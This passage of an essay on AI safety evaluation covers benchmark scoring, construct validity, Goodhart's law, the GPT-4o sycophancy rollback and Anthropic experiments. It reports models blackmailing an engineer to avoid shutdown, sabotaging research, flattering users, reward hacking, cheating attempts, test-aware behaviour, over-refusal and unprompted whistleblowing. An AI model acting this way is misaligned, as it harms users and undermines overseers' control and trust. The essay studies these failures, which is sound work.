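| C, knows nearly everything and never declines | 980 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% | 96 |
| D, always declines | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Model C has the worst possible guessing rate, although it gives fewer wrong answers than A or B. Model D has a perfect rate but is useless because it always declines to answer. The index ranks C first, but it also scores D too highly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always declined would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. None of those models came close to always declining, but *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, found three models that declined about half its questions or more. A guessing rate should therefore always appear next to accuracy.

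The index also assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer instead does *k* times as much harm, Model A scores 600 − 240*k* and Model B scores 500 − 50*k*. Model A is the better choice until *k* reaches about 0.53, where the two are equal, and Model B is better after that. For a pub quiz *k* might be zero, while for drug doses it could be in the hundreds, so the scoring rule depends on who will use the model and what for.

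Scoring by accuracy alone sets *k* to zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. This may be one reason why models guess. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier criticism of such benchmarks for rewarding models that guess over models that decline to answer.

### Baselines, graders and secret tasks

The human baseline for a test of guessing could come from specialists who answer the same questions under the same instructions. If they guess on 30% of the questions they can't answer, Model B's 10% looks impressive. Only about a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with humans.

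Testers should also work out what a model could score with no skill. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and judge which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. That beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Always answering "unsafe" scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the two kinds of record.

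A grader then has to apply the scoring rule to thousands of answers. If the grader is another language model, the network says testers should check its verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how often they agree. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most closely with the humans. They also tested that model, so it graded some of its own answers. The reference answers are short, which leaves little room for favouritism, though there would be more if the model were grading essays.

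A grader's mistakes affect some models more than others. Suppose it marks one in ten refusals as wrong answers. Model B's guessing rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, while Model A's rises only from 60% to 64% because A declines less often. The human check therefore needs to include plenty of refusals, and a small random sample of Model A's answers might contain too few.

Keeping the questions and answers private makes it less likely that a later model has seen them in training, but harder for outsiders to find bad questions. As a compromise, Canada's AI safety institute suggests that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but hold back dangerous material and anything that could contaminate later tests.

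To keep tuning separate from scoring, the network recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for early experiments, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. If only 250 of the 1,000 questions count towards the result, Model B will fail to answer about 125 of them correctly. The 95% margin of error on its 10% guessing rate is then about five percentage points either way, twice what it would be with all 1,000.

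The network says the rubric and graders should stay the same when comparing models. Choosing prompts is harder, because using the same prompt shows clearly how models differ in their responses to it, but testing what each model can do may require a different prompt for each. The network's guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out propensity tests and the design of new tests. Guessing is a propensity, so the advice on graders and question sets is easier to apply to it than the advice on getting the best performance out of a model.

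### Whether the test measures what its name promises

A team can follow all seven steps and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity depends on ruling out other explanations of the score. A low guessing rate might mean a model knows the limits of its knowledge, or only that it declines a lot. *PhantomBench* found signs that it declines a lot, since models that often declined questions about made-up concepts also tended to decline questions about real ones. To tell the two explanations apart, testers need to include questions the model can answer and see whether it declines those as well.

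Psychologists use two standard checks: whether a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same property (convergent validity), and whether they agree less with those from tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If our guessing test ranked models in the same order as a general knowledge exam, it would fail the second check.

Many benchmark designers don't show that they have done this work. About 53% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures involve some judgment, as two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the property, testing unrelated skills separately, and choosing a representative sample of tasks. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids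 calculators and so uses easy numbers. A good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

### The Safetywashing check

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the discriminant check to safety benchmarks. They suspected that many of these benchmarks actually measured general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model and announce its higher safety scores as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing.

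The analysis began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each column was rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores didn't dominate. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differed most. If *B* is the rescaled table and *w* the list of weights, *Bw* gives one capability score for each model. These scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had no chat training, gave 78%.

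Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

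| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
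| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability. Results were especially mixed on moral behaviour, where more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A developer who reported only the score on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral considerations, would have missed the increase in flattery.

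The scoring rule alone can determine whether a benchmark measures capability. A calibrated model, for example, is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A benchmark that used the Brier score to measure calibration would rank the second model higher only because it gets more answers right.

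The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When they used the square root of the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%. They didn't test the guessing rate, but Jackson and colleagues found, mildly encouragingly, that general capability didn't reliably predict it.

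### How much a correlation can show

A high correlation suggests that a benchmark may add little to what capability tests already show, but it doesn't prove that the property it measures is unimportant. If smarter models cause fewer accidents, a good test of accidents will track capability. Ren and colleagues would reply that safety researchers should then work on problems that bigger models won't fix by themselves, and that developers shouldn't claim the improvement as a separate safety achievement.

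A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would have a correlation near zero with capability too. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true one anywhere from about zero to almost 70%, so it is hard to separate "low" correlations from "high" ones.

A more serious objection is that the correlations may reflect when developers made the models. Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if neither affected the other. If developers started removing dangerous biology knowledge from their models, the WMDP correlation could shrink or change sign even if the questions stayed the same. Someone could also get a lower correlation by choosing different models.

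Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend reassessing benchmarks as training methods change, and for them a correlation can serve as a warning even if it isn't causal. But the correlation depends on the models tested as well as the benchmark. Theirs included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind today's best, so the figures are out of date, though the method is easy to repeat on newer models.

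Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, went further, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis. Their findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, so a difference between the two periods can't fully explain them, although models also changed within each period.

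Their results support Ren and colleagues' warning for some benchmarks, and also show that benchmarks presented as measures of the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. Desai and colleagues avoid calling this bad design, since a word like "bias" may cover several properties. But it means a developer can't report the result of one bias benchmark as a measure of bias in general.

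The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can go wrong. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that is just bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report results for when they release a model.

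A benchmark's format also affected how it ranked models, sometimes more than its subject did. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which models answered freely and a language model graded the answers. Our guessing test could have the same problem, so the testers should try it in at least two formats.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between capability and safety on benchmarks for agents. They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. In a sample of seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

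Another weakness of AgentHarm, which correlations alone wouldn't reveal, is that a model that tries a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. This is because AgentHarm scores how much of the task the model completes. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, but it may have either refused the tasks or tried and failed to complete them.

### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

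Correlations can show that a benchmark overlaps with others, but not what all of them miss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to find those gaps. The researchers searched major conferences and preprints for terms such as "safety", "fairness" and "red teaming" together with "benchmark", then checked the results by hand. They coded the benchmarks in batches, with a second author checking each one. After 160 they had stopped finding new kinds of problem, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This works well for finding common faults, but the sample isn't random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field.

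- **Coverage:** 81% tested only for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts. Just two of the 210 looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.
- **Scoring:** 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.
- **Realism:** 68% used isolated exchanges of a single turn, although many harms develop over a longer conversation.
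- **Grounding:** Only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

Some limitations of safety benchmarks are worse than others. Using a fixed list of known risks makes a benchmark repeatable, and red-teaming is better suited to finding new risks. A pass-or-fail score is fine when the failures are about equally bad, as they roughly are in a quiz, but it becomes a real problem when one rate combines rude jokes with instructions for a bomb.

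Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. Designers should state what their benchmark doesn't cover, search for new failures, and treat familiar technical problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. They should describe a failure rate as an observed frequency, not a probability of harm, justify their severity levels, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The other four recommendations are about measurement. Designers should explain whose values define a harm, record exact versions and settings, draw on real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with help from the people the harms affect.

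Their most useful example turns a failure rate into something closer to risk by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a large collection of real conversations. Llama 3 8B, an older model, refused similar shares of a benchmark's sexual requests (80.2%) and violent or extremist requests (79.3%). But sexual requests made up 5.93% of the real conversations and violent or extremist ones 0.79%, so the estimate is about 117 failures per 10,000 requests for the first category and 16 for the second.

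This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, which may not be true. The users in the collection may not be typical either. Yu and colleagues offer the numbers only as rough estimates. A frequency also leaves out severity, since one successful request for help with an attack could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. They suggest multiplying the frequency by an estimate of the harm each failure causes. For copyright violations on a medium-sized platform, they estimated a liability in the tens of thousands of dollars a year. For rare disasters, there is much less evidence on which to base an estimate of harm.

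## Whether measured targets serve better than expert impressions

Since many safety benchmarks have serious gaps, a developer might prefer to ask experienced people what they think of a model after using it for a week. Safety researchers often rely on this sort of judgement already, asking respected colleagues whether a method is promising. Some researchers would like to replace much of this judgement with measured targets, meaning agreed numbers that people try to improve. Others think this would do more harm than good.

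### The argument for a number

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave one version of the argument in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide to building benchmarks drafted in 2022. Isabella Duan made a longer case that year in *Race to the Top*. In 2025 Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to alignment research in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

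1. Researchers make faster progress when they can tell whether a method works.
2. With an agreed number, they can tell during a project. Without one, they often have to wait for colleagues' reactions to the finished paper.
3. People who disagree can compare their methods on the same number, so money and staff can go to the methods that do best.
4. Newcomers get a clear job, and they can show that they have done it without first winning over a few senior figures.
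5. For at least some safety properties, it is possible to build a number that keeps tracking the property while people work to raise it.
6. Safety researchers should therefore build such numbers and try to improve them.

Marks supports the first four premises by comparing alignment with other parts of AI research. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They could cheat on this measure, but few do, and they broadly agree that lower perplexity is progress. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure. If one of them stops models from cheating on programming tasks, but the models still flatter users, it's unclear whether that is progress on alignment or only a fix for one symptom. Researchers therefore argue about which approaches are working, and a few prominent people's views have a lot of influence. Marks points out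 that these people don't all agree, so some of them must be wrong.

Hendrycks and Woodside go further in preferring numbers to impressions. They advise against benchmarks that need people to judge each result, partly because of the cost and partly because they think relying on human judges suggests the designers have no clear idea of what good performance is. They want a single overall score, since few people will remember a dozen. This is good advice for making a benchmark popular, but an average can hide a rare and severe failure.

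Duan's argument is more about institutions. Companies want their models to look impressive, so they will invest more in safety if a public score makes safety impressive too. Regulators also benefit, because without measurements they have to trust the judgment of auditors, who may be incompetent or have interests of their own. Duan doesn't expect companies to build enough of these tests themselves, since a company has little reason to publish a test that makes its model look bad.

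Most of the disagreement is about premise 5. The benefits described in the other premises depend on someone being able to build a measure that remains valid when people try to raise their scores on it.

### Ngo's objection and Marks's reply

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed strongly in the comments on Marks's post, calling "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the greatest scientific advances replace existing concepts, so metrics based on the old concepts can't measure them. Before Darwin, nobody could have listed the open problems in biology that evolution would solve. And if physicists after Galileo had picked a number and spent their careers raising it, they would have missed most later discoveries, because they didn't know which numbers mattered.

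Ngo also thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning engineers already raise scores without deeply understanding what they have built, and he wants alignment researchers to supply that understanding. He sees most of what Marks complains about as signs of a healthy young field. In his view, newcomers don't know what to work on because the subject is confusing, and making them more confident would make them worse at finding the truth. He thinks good researchers get plenty of feedback from their experiments and can judge their own work. He would rather have no metric than a bad one, because a bad one would mislead them.

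Marks replied that one good way to validate an insight is to use it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He also argued that Ngo's point about Darwin, if it holds, counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, scored or not. He added that even if confusion is normal in a young field, an advance that helped people see which approaches were working would still be welcome.

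The two men agree on more than the exchange suggests. Marks wrote that he strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and that he thinks the same of bad concrete problems. Both accept that researchers may have an insight before they know which problems it solves. Marks was also defending one particular metric rather than urging everyone to invent metrics. It measures how often AI agents equipped with a researcher's tool can find faults that other researchers have planted in a model.

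Ngo wrote little about whether this metric is any good, and Marks claimed only that it had the right general form. At the time, Marks had one high-quality test model for open-ended searches, which he estimated had taken eight to twelve months of full-time work to build. He worried that researchers would develop methods that worked on planted faults but failed on natural ones. Another commenter said that even a perfect record on planted faults would not persuade them that a new model was aligned, because an advanced model might exploit whatever the testers had overlooked.

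Duan disagrees with Marks and Ngo, and thinks bad benchmarks are probably better than none, because critics can expose a flawed benchmark more easily than a flawed habit that companies call "best practice". This is plausible for flaws that outsiders can see, such as wrong answers in a quiz's key. It is less plausible for Duan's own example of a crude honesty test that penalises only obvious lies. Such a test favours both honest models and models that are good at hiding dishonesty. Their scores would look the same, and critics might not find the flaw until someone had relied on the test.

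Ngo's objection applies more to research than to decisions about a finished model. His examples are scientific theories, while a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs a much narrower answer. Ngo partly allows for this when he says that people who know in advance which number they want to improve are doing engineering, and that some people should do it. But he expects little from engineering without a firm scientific foundation.

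The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in the fifth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks a lot of alignment research looks like ordinary science, which is harder to evaluate than a task with a single score but which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder still, because people check it mainly by thinking about it, and they often disagree. On this view, measured targets suit work that researchers can check by experiment, and Ngo is mostly right about the rest.

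### Goodhart's law

Ngo's worry about bad metrics is close to Goodhart's law, an idea from economic policy that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a developer wants a model that won't help people commit crimes, and measures the share of 1,000 harmful requests that it refuses. Among models that nobody has trained for this test, a higher share probably indicates a more careful model. But once the developer starts training models to raise the share, a model can do well by refusing any request that mentions a knife or a poison. Such a model won't tell a cook how to sharpen a knife, but it will still help a poisoner who avoids the word "poison". The developer may see a score close to 100% and still have learned very little about the risk.

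*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing and safety, uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four ways in which a measure can fail. All four could happen to the refusal test:

- **Regressional:** The developer picks the highest scorer of twenty versions. Part of its lead is luck, so it does worse on new requests.
- **Extremal:** The score and real caution rise together up to about 90%. The last few points come from refusing the cook.
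- **Causal:** Careful models often apologise when they refuse, so the scorer counts apologies. Training a model to apologise raises its score, but it then gives the instructions anyway.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with other aims exploits the test. A company might train on leaked questions, or a model that recognises the test might refuse only there.

The damage from optimizing a measure depends on how hard people optimize it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. In this model, if very large errors are rare compared with large differences in the goal itself, a higher score keeps meaning more of what the developer wants. If they are more common, raising the score further eventually becomes useless, which the paper calls weak Goodhart. If they are more common still, it eventually becomes harmful, which the paper calls strong Goodhart.

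Searching through more candidate models for the highest score can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a loophole that earns it a perfect score, and no other candidate gets a perfect score. A developer who tries ten candidates and keeps the best has about a 1% chance of choosing one that exploits the loophole. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. If the models that exploit the loophole are about as safe as the average candidate, the developer has gained nothing from the search. If they are less safe, picking a candidate at random would have been better.

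*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result from training a legal-reasoning model. The researchers rewarded surface features of the model's answers and separately tracked the reward they cared about. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the surface reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training had pushed the surface features as far as the answer length limit allowed.

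That experiment used a deliberately poor measure. A better one may work for a while before it fails. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality early in training, but the score becomes a less reliable sign of quality later, as the model learns to look good to whatever is scoring it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites a finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that enough training against an imperfect model of human preferences can reduce performance as judged by a better model of those preferences. The score being optimised can keep rising during this decline, so the developer needs other evidence to know when to stop. The textbook recommends several kinds, including human judgements not used in training.

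### How well people predicted AI progress

Expert judgement has also been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

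Todd expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

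Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was close to right on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, where the median was 20 percentage points too low, and hacking is one of the worst abilities to underestimate in a model.

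These results apply most directly to the common safety judgement that models can't do some dangerous thing yet, so nobody needs to test for it. That judgement is a capability forecast, and capability forecasts over this period were usually too low, which is a good reason to run the test anyway.

The results are much weaker evidence about other safety judgements. A forecaster guesses what future models will do, while a tester who has spent two days with a model reports on something that already exists, and someone could be bad at forecasting but good at testing. Also, Todd could score a forecast only where people had agreed on something to measure. His results therefore can't show whether measurement works better than judgement for properties that nobody knows how to measure, including many of the most worrying safety properties.

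Todd's experience does support the first premise, though. He had assumed the faster trend that began in 2024 might slow down. He had also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale, since by his account going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Because the benchmarks let him see how far off he was, he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

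### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case on the other side began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

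OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Before the launch, the company had run automated tests of chat, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. It had run safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, and a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

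The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that informed the launch measured it. The company launched the model on the basis of the test results and user feedback, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

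Part of the cause was a measured target, a new reward that OpenAI had added to the model's training based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

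OpenAI's two favourable sources of evidence, users' clicks in training and users' reactions in the trial, could both be misleading for the same reason. If training has taught a model to please people, people who try it will probably be pleased. The trial could have helped catch a model that users disliked, but it was a poor check on one they liked too much.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the trial overrule the vibe checks. That seems right about this launch, but one case with a known bad ending can't settle how reliable testers' impressions are. The testers didn't identify sycophancy, and OpenAI says that some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also didn't publish how often its testers have had a bad feeling about an update that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all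 updates, their unease about this one was very weak evidence of a problem.

The case does show that good scores on other properties are not evidence against a complaint about something nobody has measured. The maths results were presumably accurate, but they didn't show whether the model flattered people.

In response, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when the trial results look good, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. If those tests are reliable, a tester with a similar feeling about a later update can ask for a score, but the tests won't help with problems that nobody has thought to measure.

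### When a test becomes a training target

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it didn't train GPT-4o on one. A developer that has a test for a fault will be tempted to train the model on similar cases until the score improves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training at Anthropic and compared it with less direct methods.

Their test put models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means. In one, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The other two involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The team worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before Anthropic published the scenarios. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three dilemmas.

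They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI model declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then told the model writing the examples to think about ethics and honesty, and removed those instructions before training. The new examples explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored it. Training on the new examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and using almost three times as much training data reduced it to about 1%.

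Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a developer looking only at this test would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

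The team got better results from data that looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The model is not in danger and has no tools to misuse. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like data, but it reduced the misbehaviour rate by the same amount. The resulting model also did better on the separate audit.

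The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The audit results are more important evidence than the dilemma results, because Kutasov and colleagues used the dilemmas to compare the many sets of training data they tried. Choosing the data that scores best on a test also optimises for that test, even if no training example resembles it, so the advice data's low rate on the dilemmas could partly reflect that choice. The separate audit is a better check, though the team used an older version of it, and it too covers a limited set of failures. The experiments also come from one company and mostly use its smaller models.

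Kutasov and colleagues think training on the test is sensible for a narrow fault. If a particular jailbreak gets past a model's refusals, the developer can train on it and check that it no longer works. But they think blackmail in a fictional office is different, because it is a symptom of a broader problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more kinds of failure in frontier models a year after the original blackmail scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A low blackmail rate would not have helped much in predicting these failures.

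Optimising for a safety score can still work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude tried to improve smaller models' scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Claude's best methods also worked on benchmarks it hadn't seen during the experiment, in adversarial conversations simulated by a separate tool, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

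The set-up had several protections against Goodhart's law. The researchers typically used three to five benchmarks for each failure, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one. They rejected any method that reduced the model's general abilities, so Claude couldn't succeed by making the model refuse everything. Another model checked about 1,600 records of Claude's work for cheating and found attempts in 39. However, Anthropic warns that the failures were narrow and that some real failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

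The experiment also supports premise 1. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, on average, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Anthropic acknowledges, because Claude could test an idea and try again, more than 150 times in one run, and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score. But that unfairness is roughly Marks's point, that being able to see whether a method worked gives people a large advantage.

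Taken with Kutasov and colleagues' results, this suggests that a developer can use a test as a training target if it keeps other tests out of both the training data and the choice between versions. If a developer rejects five versions because of bad audit results and releases the sixth, the audit has become a target too, and the developer needs a new audit.

### When a number should overrule a judgement

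A measurement should override an expert's impression when it captures the property in dispute, the result is too large to be chance, and nobody has been training or selecting models to improve the score. The clearest case is a success on a capability test. If a specialist believes that models can't exploit a certain kind of security flaw, and a model does it in a test that someone has checked for cheating, the specialist is wrong. A failure on the same test would be much weaker evidence that models can't do it, because the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability.

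A bad score should outweigh a good impression. If a model deceives its users in 8% of cases on a test kept out of training, it doesn't matter much that the staff found it honest and pleasant, because a skilled liar would probably make the same impression.

A developer should put a tester's judgement above a good score when the tester has noticed something the tests don't cover, or when the model has been trained to score well on them. The tester doesn't have to know what is wrong. The developer should hold the release while the tester collects the conversations that seemed off, other people try to reproduce the problem, and someone writes a test for it. If that test is sound and the model does well on it, the developer should go by the score. In conceptual research it may not be possible to write such a test, and Ngo's advice to rely on researchers' judgement is hard to improve on there.

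An impression can be wrong most of the time and still justify a delay. Suppose that 2% of updates have a serious fault that the tests miss. A tester feels uneasy about 60% of those updates, and also about 10% of the sound ones. When the tester feels uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

(0.6 × 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 11%.

About nine in ten warnings based on one tester's unease are false alarms, so a warning means roughly a 10% chance of a fault. If releasing a faulty update would do twenty times as much harm as a delay that would find the fault, the developer should delay whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%, and one warning is enough. If it would do only five times as much harm, the chance has to be above 20%, and one warning isn't enough. A second uneasy tester with the same record would raise the chance to about 42%, as long as the two hadn't discussed the update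 first.

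## Using tests to find a model's shortcomings

A tester's unease is one way to discover a fault that no test covers. Developers also search for such faults deliberately. For this they need situations that differ as much as possible, and somebody has to read the many odd conversations that result. To score a fault they already know about, by contrast, testers write many situations in which it could appear and count how often it does.

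A search can report faults that aren't real, or it can miss real ones. People can check a reported fault by reading the conversations and trying to reproduce it. Missed faults are much harder to check for, because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults to compare the results with.

### From an odd conversation to a fix

Searching for shortcomings starts a cycle. Testers probe the model broadly, form a hypothesis about a fault, write a targeted test for it, try a fix, and then retest the model on cases they did not use to develop the fix.

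Anthropic took the first three steps in 2025 to study whistleblowing by AI models. While probing a range of models, its researchers saw some of them try to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for, without being asked. Anthropic thinks this is generally inappropriate for current models, which often have only some of the facts and could leak private information. To find the cause, the researchers gave seven models routine office jobs, hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files, and changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone, when the company's leaders weren't involved, and when the wrongdoing was milder. But some models still tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that these models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than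 trying to prevent harm.

A targeted test can also show that the hypothesis behind it was wrong. People sometimes avoid information because knowing it would oblige them to act. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models do the same. Four models had to decide whether to launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection, and could look at safety evidence first. How often they looked ranged from 48.3% of trials for o3 to 96.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

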